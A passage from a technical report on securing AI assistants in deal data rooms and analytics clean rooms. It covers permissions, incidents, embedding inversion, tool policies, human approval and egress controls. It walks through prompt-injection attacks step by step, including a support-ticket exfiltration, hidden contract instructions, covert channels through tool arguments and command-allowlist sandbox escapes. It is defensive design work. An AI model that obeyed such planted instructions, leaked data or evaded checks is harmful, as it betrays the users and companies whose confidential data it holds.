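Some systems ask a language model to decide what each user may see. *ARBITER* (2025) tested this on made-up roles and documents and got 85% accuracy, or about one wrong decision in seven. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for retrieval systems, cites a confidentiality filter that caught only 74% of what it should have when users didn't name the project they were asking about. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) instead puts a check that compares groups between the assistant and the documents.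 The check never sees the user's request, so the wording of the request can't affect its decision.

Fixed rules still need documents to be labelled correctly. The survey also cites retrieval defences that remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the document labels were wrong.

Filtering can also make an answer misleading. DataRobot removes forbidden passages silently, so the agent answers as if they didn't exist. The sales manager's assistant might tell him that no customer gets a discount. Every answer should include the same notice that it covers only documents the user may open, so that the notice doesn't reveal whether anything is missing.

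### Whose rights the assistant uses

*Hasty Adoption of Internal AI Tools Can Expose Sensitive Data* (Norris, Rosenthal-Larrea and Nickles, 2026) describes a hypothetical intern who gets a list of acquisition targets by telling his company's new AI tool that he is a board member. To prevent this, the software must take the user's identity from the login and ignore any claims about identity in the prompt.

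An assistant can connect to the data room in two ways. With delegated access, the sales manager logs in and the data room gives the assistant a token, a temporary digital pass that carries his identity. With a service account, the assistant logs in under its own identity and often has permission to open everything, because it has to serve all users.

Suppose a sales manager asks the assistant for a price agreement he isn't allowed to see. The data room will block the request if the assistant sends it with the manager's own token, but not if the assistant uses a service account that has access to the file. In that case, the agreement is protected only by any checks the assistant's developer added, or by the model refusing to disclose it.

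An assistant that hands over the file is a confused deputy, a program tricked into using rights its requester lacks. The classic example, which *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells, is a compiler, a program that translates code. It had the right to write usage statistics in a protected directory, which also held the billing file. A user asked it to save some debugging output and gave the billing file's name as the destination. The compiler overwrote the file, which the user had no right to touch. In symbols, if *U* is the user, *D* the deputy and *a* the action, the problem arises when *D* carries out *a* at *U*'s request and

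*a* ∉ rights(*U*), but *a* ∈ rights(*D*)

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to list everyone's salaries. The employee can't open the personnel database, but the agent can. The attack is an ordinary question from a properly logged-in user and needs no hidden instructions.

The remedy is to give each session only the rights that the user has and the task needs:

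rights(session) = rights(user) ∩ rights(task)

For example, the lawyer may be allowed to edit folders, but a research session on her behalf should only be able to read them. Limiting the session to her rights doesn't stop prompt injection, because an instruction hidden in a contract can still make the AI system use any right the session has.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, three widely available toolkits for building agents. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the user may use a tool with the particular values the model has chosen. In a data room, such a toolkit would control whether the assistant can open documents but not which ones, so the data room has to check whether the user may see each document.

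The problem gets harder when one agent passes work to another. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and one message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a finance agent without saying that the task was read-only. The payment system accepts the login as valid and makes the payment. *DelegateGuard* (2026) prevents this by letting each agent pass on only rights it already has. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) also requires a cryptographic record that traces every step back to a person's permission.

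### Failures at Asana and Microsoft

On 1 May 2025 Asana, which makes project management software, released a Model Context Protocol server so that AI assistants could reach its customers' data. On 4 June it found a bug that could show users data from other organisations, as UpGuard (2025) reports. The exposed material could include tasks, comments and uploaded files, and Asana estimated that about 1,000 customers were affected, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). The company took the server offline and fixed the code. SANS's *NewsBites* adds that Asana reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect manually. There was no sign that anyone had viewed another organisation's data.

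Asana's incident report didn't explain the coding error. Adversa AI's *Asana AI Incident*, a security vendor's account, attributes it to a cache, a store of recent answers that the server reuses to save time. The server allegedly reused answers without checking which organisation was asking. Asana hasn't confirmed this, but the same mistake could easily happen in a data room. If the sales manager asks a question that the lawyer has already asked, a cache that compares only the wording will give the sales manager the lawyer's answer. The cache has to treat identical questions as different when the people asking have different access rights.

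In January 2026, customers reported that Microsoft's Copilot Chat was summarising e-mails labelled confidential, despite a policy that should have kept them out of its answers. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's explanation that a code error let in items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft later said it had addressed the problem. As John notes, the e-mails were in users' own folders, so the error didn't give them access to other people's mail. But a seller who labels a folder "no AI" depends on the same kind of rule, and leaving that folder out of the index would be safer.

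### Keeping the clean team's work separate

Leaks can happen even when every permission check works. Suppose the lawyer asks the assistant to write an update for the whole deal team. The assistant reads the price table and writes that Northgate pays 14% below the list price. The lawyer is allowed to read the table and to send updates to the deal team, so the permission checks don't block the update. *DelegateGuard* proves more generally that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends cannot prevent leaks to a recipient the agent is allowed to contact, if outsiders can see what that recipient receives.

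The model's own judgement is a poor substitute for a check on content. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports that agents disclosed confidential information in 87 out of 100 simulated publishing tasks set by the security company Cyberhaven. Cyberhaven sells data protection and designed the tasks itself, so the figure doesn't show how often this happens in real companies.

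The assistant's memory can leak the same fact less visibly. Many assistants save notes for later sessions. If the deal team shares one memory, a note about Northgate's price may turn up when the sales manager asks about Northgate a week later. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, describes attacks that make an agent reveal records it had stored for other users.

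The clean team therefore needs its own index, sessions and memory. An update for the deal team would go through these steps:

1. The lawyer works in a clean-team session, which saves its notes only to the clean team's memory.
2. The assistant writes the draft to a folder that only the clean team can open.
3. Outside counsel reads the draft, removes anything the deal team must not see and approves the rest.
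4. Software copies the approved text to the deal team's folder as a new document with its own permissions, and adds it to the ordinary index.
5. The deal team's assistant starts with an empty input. It can read the approved text, but not the draft, the lawyer's conversation or her notes.

The clean-team session can also search the ordinary index, because the clean team may read those documents. Its output must stay within the clean team until counsel approves it. Counsel should also check the references, since a file name such as "Northgate rebate 2026" reveals something even to a reader who can't open the file.

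### Permissions that change during a deal

Suppose a consultant leaves the clean team to work on the buyer's pricing. The data room removes his access at once, but a search index with its own copy of the permissions may take longer to update. DataRobot updates its copy "within minutes", and until then a search could still return price agreements to him. To close this gap, the software can check each search result against the data room's current permissions and give the model only the documents he may still open.

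A session already in progress has to be handled separately, because the passages the AI system has retrieved are still in its input. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that withdrawing a permission during a long task must interrupt the agents working on it, since checking permissions only at the start isn't enough. It also warns that when an operator stops a supervising agent, the agents it started may keep running. The operator therefore has to stop all of the consultant's sessions and close his access to saved conversations.

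Removing individual facts from memory is harder. Lahjouji and Colaco found no control that fully handles deleting or revoking what an agent has already written to memory. A separate memory for the clean team makes this easier to manage, because a consultant who leaves the team loses access to all of it.

### Tables and redacted documents

Folder permissions are too coarse for the price table. An adviser on the German business may need only the German customers, which requires a rule on rows. The deal team may need every customer's region and contract length but not the price, which requires a rule on columns.

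The database should apply these rules under the user's identity before any results reach the model. It can do this with a masking view, a version of the table that leaves out or blanks the forbidden parts. Telling the model not to request the price column is much weaker. Lahjouji and Colaco cite tests in which even strong models handled such role-based rules poorly. The assistant's description of the table should also come from the view, because the sales manager would learn something from a column name like "discount if sold" even without the figures.

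These rules protect the table only while it stays in the database. If someone exports it to a spreadsheet and uploads that to the room, anyone who can open the file can read every row. The operator would also bypass the rules by indexing the table's rows as text passages. Even with the right rules in place, a user may be able to work out individual prices from permitted totals.

Contracts raise a similar difficulty. The whole deal team may need a supply agreement's cancellation clause but must not see its price schedule. The seller can put a redacted version in the ordinary index and the original in the clean team's index.

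Redaction has to come before indexing. If the software indexes the original and hides the price only when it displays the passage, searches still match the hidden text. The sales manager could search for possible prices and see which one brings up the Northgate contract.

Removing too much makes the document useless, so the seller may replace a price with a range, or a customer's name with a code such as "Customer 17". Using the same code across documents lets the buyer compare contracts, but it also lets a reader collect everything about Customer 17 and perhaps identify the customer.

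### Recovering text from embeddings

Storing only embeddings can still expose the text, because software can often reconstruct it from these lists of numbers. In a method called vec2text, one model guesses the text from its embedding. The attacker runs the guess through the original embedding model and compares the result with the stolen embedding. A second model uses the difference to revise the guess, and the process repeats.

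*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested this on three embedding models, using 800 texts of each of five kinds, each 60 to 80 characters long, and allowing up to five revisions. The table shows how often the method recovered the exact text, ignoring capital letters and spacing.

| Embedding model | Health-related prompts | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
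| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base | 14.8% | 11.1% |

Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about two and a half days on five workstation graphics processors, which a serious attacker could afford.

The health-related texts were prompts such as questions about symptoms, and their stock phrases may have made them easier to guess than patients' records. The researchers also didn't measure how often names and numbers were recovered correctly. Exact recovery should be much rarer for a passage of several hundred words, because a vector of the same size must represent far more text. But an attacker may need only a customer's name and a price, and an index that stores each line of a price list separately would be especially exposed.

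According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), every attack of this kind needs either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and vectors. Anyone can get access to a commercial embedding model by opening an account, so this requirement offers little protection. A newer method, Zero2Text, needs no leaked pairs and no training. The operator should therefore protect embeddings as strictly as the documents they came from. In many systems a thief won't need to reconstruct the text, because the index stores the passages next to the vectors.

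### What data room suppliers claim

Data room suppliers say their AI connections follow the permissions already in the room. Datasite (2026) launched a Model Context Protocol server in April 2026 for assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, and says its search engine enforces permissions "at the infrastructure level". Datasite also tells customers that the assistant can do only what the signed-in user may do. This design, delegated access with a check outside the model, is the right one if it works as described. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Datasite & Harvey link deal documents to AI workflows* that the same permissions are supposed to apply when lawyers open Datasite files in Harvey, a legal AI tool.

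*AI-driven deal privacy*, a guide from another vendor, Intralinks, also describes an AI that inherits the user's rights and follows permission changes in real time. Intralinks' gateway for outside AI tools was still in "Controlled Availability" when the company published *DealCentre Connect Launch FactSheet* (2026). *MCP Data Rooms in 2026* (Jia, 2026) counts four suppliers that publicly offered a Model Context Protocol server by August: Datasite, Ideals, DealRoom and Jia's own company, Peony. The protocol doesn't enforce permissions, so each supplier has to enforce them in its own server.

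Datasite's claim that documents "never leave" applies only to complete files. Datasite's *What information is passed to the AI model?* explains that the model may receive excerpts and metadata.

Inherited rights can also be too broad. Anthropic's *Datasite*, the connector's page for Claude users, lists 19 tools, including ones for inviting users, managing roles and changing permissions. Bidders normally can't do these things, but the seller's administrator can, and so can an assistant that inherits the administrator's rights. A bidder could try to get a restricted folder opened by hiding an instruction to the assistant in a question to the seller. The administrator should therefore use the assistant from a separate read-only account.

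There is little outside evidence that the permissions work. *Datasite Connector Risk*, a listing by the security company PromptArmor, classes the connector as "read and write" and names the same tools, but doesn't report a test of the permissions. Anthropic warns that it cannot verify that connectors work as intended or that they won't change. Asana's bug went undiscovered for nearly five weeks. The seller can test the permissions before adding the real price agreements by putting a dummy document in the clean-team folder, logging in with a sales manager's rights and checking whether the assistant finds it.

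## Restricting tools, queries and commands

Permissions limit which documents and rows the assistant can reach, but the operator must also decide what the assistant may do with them. The operator could let it fill in one value in a query that a person wrote, write its own queries, or run any program on the machine. Letting the assistant do more makes it useful for more tasks, but also gives an attacker more options once the assistant obeys a hidden instruction.

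| What the agent has | What it can still do after a successful injection | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Query templates | Run an approved query with values the attacker chose | Any question nobody wrote a template for |
| Tools with checked arguments | Misuse a permitted action, such as posting a misleading question | Any step that has no tool |
| Free SQL through a restricted database role | Read and combine everything the role can read | Changes to the data, and anything the role can't see |
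| A command line | Anything its account on the machine can do | Almost none |

### Query templates

A query template is an SQL query with blanks. For the newspaper and the grocery store, a template might count the customers they share and let the analyst fill in a blank to group them by city or age band. If the blank accepts only those two columns, an agent under an attacker's control could choose the wrong grouping but could not get a list of e-mail addresses.

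Snowflake's clean-room agent, a chat interface that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, has a narrow set of functions. Snowflake lists two supported templates: Audience Overlap, which counts the records that two datasets have in common, and Audience Overlap Activation, which lists those records with their attributes and exports the list to an approved account. The agent can also join a collaboration, describe it and show past analyses. A user needs one permission to use the agent and another to run analyses in a given collaboration, so access to the agent alone doesn't give access to any data.

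An injection that triggers the first of the two templates produces an unrequested count, while one that triggers the second sends individual records out of the clean room. The records can only go to an approved account, but that account may belong to the other company, and the disclosure can't be undone. Companies that only want to measure advertising should leave activation switched off.

How well a template restricts the agent depends on what its blanks accept. Snowflake's *Design custom templates* warns that a clean room doesn't automatically check a column against the data owner's policy. The template's author has to attach a filter to each blank, or the policy won't apply. If the author lets the caller supply a whole condition as SQL, an agent can pick out any group it can describe. AWS limits the blanks in its templates to literal values, such as a date or a number. Before approving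 a template, a data provider should work out the worst value an agent could enter in each blank.

These restrictions make analysis less flexible. If the analyst wants to know whether the advertisement worked better at weekends and no template covers that, she has to request a new one and wait for every data provider involved to approve it. For existing templates, an assistant can help. Snowflake's *Run analysis and activation in Snowsight* describes how its coding assistant, Cortex Code, suggests values for the blanks and runs the analysis once the user confirms. The user's role needs permission for the template with or without the assistant.

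### Analysis rules at AWS and LiveRamp

A data owner can attach rules to a table and let analysts write any query that satisfies them, instead of approving each query. AWS Clean Rooms has three types of rule. An aggregation rule permits only counts, sums and averages. A list rule permits row-level lists of the records that several tables share. A custom rule permits queries that the owner has reviewed, or any query from accounts the owner trusts.

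The aggregation rule also allows only SELECT, the command that reads data, and blocks queries nested inside other queries, according to AWS's *Aggregation analysis rule*. An agent therefore has few ways to write a query the owner didn't foresee. Under a custom rule, the owner can allow "any query" from a trusted account, which according to AWS's *Allowed analyses* covers all of that account's current and future queries. If an agent uses the account, this permission also covers any query that a hidden instruction makes the agent write.

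LiveRamp, another clean room supplier, is more permissive. It allows arbitrary SQL, but a validator tests each query on synthetic data before it runs on the real data. LiveRamp's *Set Dataset Analysis Rules* says the company can catch most violations but cannot validate a query with complete certainty.

| | AWS Clean Rooms | LiveRamp |
|---|---|---|
| Table without a rule | Nobody can query it | Analysts can query it, though a default rule keeps fields labelled as personal out of analytical results |
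| Two owners with different rules | The stricter one applies | The query must pass each dataset's rules |
| Strength of the check | The service enforces the rule on every query | The validator catches "most violations" |
| Exceptions | The owner can trust an account with any query | The owner can skip the rules for a question; a partner can't |

(When a LiveRamp clean room runs on AWS, it uses AWS's validator.)

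A check that occasionally misses a bad query may be good enough for an honest analyst who writes five a day. But an agent can submit a hundred variations in an afternoon, and an attacker needs only one to get through. On LiveRamp, it would be safer to let the agent run only questions that a person has already reviewed.

Refusals can also mislead an agent. When a group is too small, AWS omits it from the result without warning, and an agent that adds up the remaining rows may report a partial sum as the full total. BigQuery, Google's database service, returns an error when a query breaks a rule, according to Google Cloud's *Restrict data access using analysis rules*. An error is easier for the agent to report correctly.

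### Tools with checked arguments

The buyer's assistant needs tools because it has to open contracts and post questions as well as query a table. A tool's arguments are the values the model fills in, such as a document number or message recipient. Limiting the agent to an allowlist of tools provides little protection if the arguments are unrestricted, because the main danger of a tool that posts questions to the seller is what those questions contain.

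In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) measured how much the arguments in a tool call matter. They built 13 tasks with 12 tools, collected 33 harmful variants of tool calls, and put four kinds of software check between the model and the tools.

| Check | Harmful variants allowed, of 33 |
|---|---|
| Allowlist of tools | 27 |
| Simple checks on arguments | 18 |
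| Hardened checks on arguments | 6 |
| Checks tied to the user's task, with a rule on confidential data | 1 |

Simple checks tend to compare text, so they can accept an address or file path that resembles an approved one. The data room can avoid much of this problem by having the model choose a document number from the index, because the system can check whether that number exists.

The researchers also ran two small open models behind the strictest check, with 156 trials for each. One model attempted the attacker's call in 64% of trials, and the check let the attack through in 1.3%. The other attempted it in 84%, and the check let it through in 7.7%. Current models would attempt the call far less often, and the attacks did not adapt to the check. The remaining weakness applies to any model, though, because no check on arguments can detect a false sentence in a permitted report.

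Even narrow arguments can carry a message. Suppose the tool for posting questions accepts only one of 4,000 document numbers and one of six types of request. The number of possible questions is 4,000 × 6 = 24,000, so each question can carry

log₂ 24,000 ≈ 14.6 bits

Restricting a tool to narrow arguments stops an AI system from sending a valuation in plain words, but the system can still reveal it through the arguments it chooses. A valuation in whole millions up to 1,000 million takes only about 10 bits to encode. A seller could hide an instruction that assigns a document to each figure, and an ordinary-looking request for an annex would then reveal the valuation. To prevent this entirely, the session that posts questions must never have read the valuation.

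### Free SQL through a restricted role

The lawyer's questions about prices won't all fit a few templates, so the operator can let the agent write its own SQL and connect it to the database under a role, a named set of rights that the database checks on every command. The role might let the agent read only one view of the price table. After an injection, the agent could read every row of that view and combine the rows however the attacker liked, but it couldn't change a price or open the payroll table.

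A 2025 flaw in a widely copied connector shows why the limit has to be in the database role. Anthropic had published the connector, a Model Context Protocol server for the PostgreSQL database, as a reference example. It was supposed to let a model read data but not alter it, so it put the database into a temporary read-only mode before passing on each of the model's queries. Datadog Security Labs found that a query could escape that mode through ordinary SQL injection, after which the only limit was what the connector's login was allowed to do.

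FAUN.dev's *MCP vulnerability case study* reports that the project was retired in May 2025 but people were still installing the unpatched package about 21,000 times a week. Anyone who has it should replace it and connect the replacement through a read-only role, so that the next flaw of this kind does less damage.

AWS fixed similar flaws in its own PostgreSQL connector in version 1.1.7. As a workaround, AWS (2026) most strongly recommends a role with minimal rights, because then "the database itself enforces the boundary regardless of what SQL reaches it". One of the flaws affected only installations whose role was an administrator's or had the right to run programs on the server (AWS, 2026). Administrator roles also bypass the rules that hide individual rows, so an assistant that connects through one can read every customer's price, whatever the lawyer's own rights are.

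### A command line

A data room assistant rarely needs a command line, but a research assistant often does. The agents that Nixon and colleagues tested wrote their own R programs, which nobody could have listed in advance. Through a prompt injection, an attacker can use an agent's command line to read any file the agent's account can read, start other software and, unless something prevents it, connect to other machines.

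Developers often give the agent an allowlist of commands it may run without asking. The command-line version of Cortex Code worked this way, but the protection failed. Snowflake's *Improper Command Detection Logic Allows RCE in Cortex Code Command-Line Interface* (2026) says that versions before 1.0.25 validated commands improperly, a flaw catalogued as CVE-2026-6442. Text hidden in a downloaded project could make the agent run an attacker's program on the user's computer, outside the sandbox and without the user's consent. Snowflake rated the severity at 8.3 out of 10, although an attack did not work every time and depended on the model. The fix installs automatically when the user restarts the program.

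*Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware* (Willison, 2026) describes a flaw that the security company PromptArmor found in the Snowflake Cortex agent. The agent had a list of commands it treated as safe, but the list didn't allow for everything those commands could contain. Willison has seen similar lists in many agent products and doesn't trust any of them. He prefers to assume that an agent can do whatever its process is allowed to do, and to limit the process from outside.

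Both failures happened because the software that checked the text interpreted it differently from the software that executed it. A text filter has to predict what a database or command line will do with every possible input, and SQL and shell languages offer many ways to write the same thing. A database avoids this problem by checking the role's rights when it is about to change a row, as an operating system does when a program tries to open a file. A rule in the prompt is weaker than a filter, since the model may not follow it.

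A command allowlist is still useful for saving people from approving harmless commands. For protection, the operator of a research environment should give each agent its own account on the machine, with permission to read one project's extract and write to one folder. Stanford University's *Responsible Agentic AI* also recommends separate accounts for agents, and read-only access unless writing is necessary. A sandbox then has to contain whatever the account can still do. Snowflake has since announced that PromptArmor will test some of its features before release, starting with work that includes a virtual-machine sandbox.

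### Policy languages

Writing rules for every tool and every kind of request is a lot of work. Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, developed, is a language for such rules with software that enforces them. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments. In simplified form, some rules for the session that posts questions might read:

```
forbid open_document when folder == "buyer drafts"
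allow  open_document when folder in seller_folders
allow  post_question when recipient == "seller"
                      and request in request_types
```

Progent applies the rules that forbid calls first and refuses any call that no rule allows. The agent gets an explanation of the refusal, so it can try another way to do the user's task.

The right conditions depend on the request. If the lawyer asks about Northgate, the agent needs Northgate's contract and not the other 1,199 customers'. Progent therefore has a language model write the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any documents. As the agent learns more, the model proposes updates. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. Progent applies a new policy *P*′ automatically only if it allows nothing new:

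*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Progent uses a solver, a program that proves logical statements, to check that a policy change would not allow more than before. A change that limits questions to one contract passes the check. If a hidden instruction causes the model to propose a new recipient, the change fails and Progent requests approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and on ASB, another set of simulated tasks.

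| Test | Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | No defence | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo | First policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo | Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |
| ASB | No defence | 70.3% |
| ASB | Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 3.9% |

With Progent, the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, while CaMeL and FIDES caused much larger drops on the same benchmark. Only 6% of updates needed approval. Progent also helped with Claude Sonnet 4, a more resistant model, reducing the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. Most of the failures on ASB involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions made them look relevant to the task. Handwritten rules reduced these failures to zero.

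A data room has few tools, and the operator controls their names, so handwritten rules are realistic there. But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes when they write policies, and because a model that writes updates can be manipulated. The solver partly addresses the second objection, since a manipulated model cannot add a permission without approval. It doesn't help if the first policy was too generous or if the person approves everything.

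Like CaMeL and FIDES, Progent doesn't stop an attacker who only makes the draft report wrong. It also doesn't stop one who gets the agent to favour one permitted option over another.

### What human approval adds

Almost every design so far ends with a person approving something. How much protection that gives is uncertain, and the best experiment available is discouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the tasks required, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

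One group approved or refused each action separately. They let through 40.3% of the unrequested actions, even though every approval prompt described the action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved. Another group set standing rules for four kinds of action: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. Overall, their rules blocked fewer unrequested actions than separate approval did.

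The participants had nothing at stake and faced no attacker. A lawyer responsible for a real deal would probably be more careful. But some of the unrequested actions looked helpful, and a well-written injection would also make its actions look helpful.

Approval prompts often lack the information a person needs to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed all actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. The typical prompt in current products is a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), and a lawyer could not evaluate that.

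When a model asks a user to approve an action, a fluent explanation can be worse than none. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes a test in which three coding agents asked for permission before accepting a malicious change to a program. The attack had already misled the models about what they had checked, so the reasoning they showed the user made the change look safe.

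When a tool call would send a question to the seller, ordinary software should build the approval screen from the call itself. The lawyer needs to see the exact text, the recipient, the documents the session has read and whether she can take the message back. Any explanation from the model should be clearly separate.

The number of approval requests also matters, because an agent under an attacker's control can keep trying. If a reviewer catches 90% of bad requests, the chance that at least one of *n* bad requests gets through is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% for ten requests, even if the reviewer never gets tired. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who does get tired, with no software check beforehand, and a persistent agent got a severe action approved every time. They propose limiting the number of requests per session and having software refuse the rest. With a limit of three, a reviewer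 who catches 90% of bad requests would still approve at least one 27% of the time, so the limit has to be combined with other restrictions.

In the same simulation, requiring a person to approve the most dangerous actions added no protection once the strictest software check was in place, because the check had already blocked them. Requiring approval for milder actions after the agent had read untrusted text reduced the average harm from a fully compromised model from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale. The simulation assumed how the reviewer would behave, so these figures aren't estimates for a real office. They suggest using people for judgements that software can't make, such as whether a permitted message contains something it shouldn't.

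*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an order for checking an agent's requests. Software first refuses actions that are never acceptable, then allows low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. An action's category depends on how much damage it could do and whether anyone can undo it.

Operators should be slow to turn repeated approvals into a permanent permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that people who keep approving may be acting from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. It also notes that agents look for another route after a refusal. A refused question to the seller should therefore count towards the session's limit.

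### A policy for the buyer's assistant

The policy below is for the clean team's lawyer. It keeps the division into two sessions. The research session has the first four tools, and the question session can only open the seller's documents and post questions. Software refuses anything not in the table.

| Tool | Permitted arguments | Limit per call | Rate limit | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search documents | A question, and folders the lawyer may open | 20 passages | 100 an hour | None |
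| Open documents | A document number from the index, read-only | 1 document | 300 a day | None |
| Query the price table | One of three templates, with customer numbers from the table | 50 rows | 30 a day | Outside counsel, for each new template |
| Draft the report | The clean team's draft folder, always as a new version | 1 section | 20 a day | Outside counsel, before release |
| Post questions to the seller | The seller as recipient, a document number and one of six request types | 1 question | 10 a day | The lawyer, for each question |

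The numbers are illustrative. An operator can find better ones by running the assistant on ordinary work for a week and setting each limit a little above the busiest day's usage. The tool server enforces the limits on arguments and rates, and the database role prevents a mistake in the server from giving access to other tables or changing a price.

The agent can still answer the lawyer's original question within these limits. It searches for cancellation rights, opens the contracts it needs and enters the customer numbers of those who can cancel into a template that returns their average price. A second template, with no blanks to fill in, returns the average price for all 1,200 customers.

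Suppose the Northgate contract contains an instruction to send the seller the buyer's valuation and delete the draft report. Dividing the work into sessions keeps the valuation from the seller, and the old draft survives because the drafting tool only adds new versions. The attacker can still make the agent waste the day's ten questions, write something false in the draft, or run a template on a single customer so that the "average" in the draft is that customer's price. Counsel has to catch any false statement or single-customer price before the report leaves the clean team.

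For an agent that writes R programs in a research environment, the policy would list the folders the agent's account can read and write, limits on running time and memory, and the person who checks the results before they leave the environment. A column of permitted arguments would be useless because the argument is a whole program.

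## Blocking write-back and outbound connections

If the operator gives the buyer's assistant read-only access, the data room and the database reject any change it requests. This protects the contracts and prices from tampering but doesn't keep them secret. Read-only access to the price table doesn't stop the assistant from reading a price and putting it somewhere the attacker can look, such as a comment, a support ticket or the address of an image on the lawyer's screen.

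Two other controls deal with that. A no-write-back rule forbids the AI system to change any store that other people, or its own later sessions, can read. Egress controls restrict the connections through which data could leave the environment. (Egress is the movement of data out by any route.)

### How a support ticket exposed a private table

Supabase hosts databases for app developers and publishes a Model Context Protocol server through which AI assistants can query them. In 2025 the security company General Analysis showed how an attacker could misuse that connection. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes the attack, which goes like this:

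1. The attacker files a support ticket that contains instructions for an AI agent.
2. A developer asks Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to list the latest tickets.
3. The agent reads the tickets from the database. It uses a powerful role that is exempt from the rules on who may see which rows.
4. It follows the instructions, reads a private table of tokens for connecting to other services, and adds the contents to the ticket as a new message.
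5. The attacker opens the ticket and reads the tokens.

The agent never contacted the attacker's computer, so a firewall would have had no connection to block. The ticket already let the company and its customers exchange messages. This one connector provided all three parts of the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) states that there were no reports of a customer losing data this way, and that the connector doesn't bypass the row rules. The tokens were still exposed because the login in the demonstration had higher rights, which the paper acknowledges.

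Any one of three controls would have saved them:

| Control | Why it stops this attack | What could still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower reading rights | The agent's role can't open the token table | Other customers' tickets, which the agent has to read for its task |
| No write-back | The agent can't add a message to the ticket | Anything it can read, if it has another way out |
| Separate sessions | The session that reads tickets can't query other tables | Other customers' tickets, if that session can reply |

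A commenter in a July 2025 Hacker News discussion of the demonstration proposed the third control. Ordinary code would sit between the two sessions, much as in the dual-model pattern. Cursor couldn't do this because it keeps everything in one context.

Of the three, only blocking write-back also keeps one customer's ticket out of another's. The task here doesn't need write access, since the developer only asked for a list. But Willison still sees an enormous risk in a read-only connection, and Supabase says prompt injection remains the main concern in that mode. The tokens can still reach the model's input and appear in its answer, and they may leak from there.

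Supabase had first wrapped query results in warnings not to follow any commands in them, checked that even weaker models resisted the attack, and experimented with classifiers. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. The company now advises developers never to connect an agent to production data (the live records of a business) and to use test databases or anonymised copies instead. A data room operator can follow this advice while setting up the assistant, but not once the buyer needs answers about the real contracts.

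According to Supabase's documentation, the current connector's read-only mode runs queries as a database user without write permission and switches off the other tools that make changes. This is harder to bypass than the temporary read-only mode in another PostgreSQL connector, which Datadog Security Labs found a way around. But the operator has to turn read-only mode on, and also has to limit the connector to one project to keep the agent from reaching every project in the account.

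### What counts as a write

A no-write-back rule covers anything the AI system leaves where someone else, or a later session, will find it, not just edits to files.

| Write | Who can read it | Does blocking it harm the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Edited file | Everyone with access to the folder | Hardly, if the assistant can save a new version elsewhere |
| Comment on a document | Anyone who can open the document, often on both sides | Hardly, because comments can go in the draft report |
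| Question to the other side | The seller and its advisers | Yes, unless a person posts the questions |
| Support ticket | Whoever filed it, and the support staff | Somewhat, because a person has to send each reply |
| Saved memory | The user's later sessions, or the whole team's if they share a memory | Somewhat, because the user has to repeat background |
| Search index entry | Everyone whose searches cover that part of the index | No, because separate software can add approved documents |
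| Shared report | The deal team, and perhaps its lenders | Yes, unless a person releases the report |

The strictest rule blocks all seven. A more flexible rule applies FIDES's permitted-flow policy to every write, allowing it only if everyone who can read the destination also has the right to read everything in the session. Under this rule, the software would have refused the new message, because the customer who filed the support ticket could read the ticket but had no right to read the tokens.

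This policy prevents leaks but not sabotage. A session that has read a hidden instruction can copy it into a comment, and another person's assistant may read that comment later. Software should therefore label anything such a session writes as untrusted, even when every reader is allowed to see it.

A read can also send information out. Microsoft (2025) points out that if an attacker can observe some effect of a tool call, the choice to make the call or not transmits one bit. The seller can observe reads through the data room's access log, so the room could show only daily totals during the deal and keep the detailed log for a later dispute.

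### Memory as a way out

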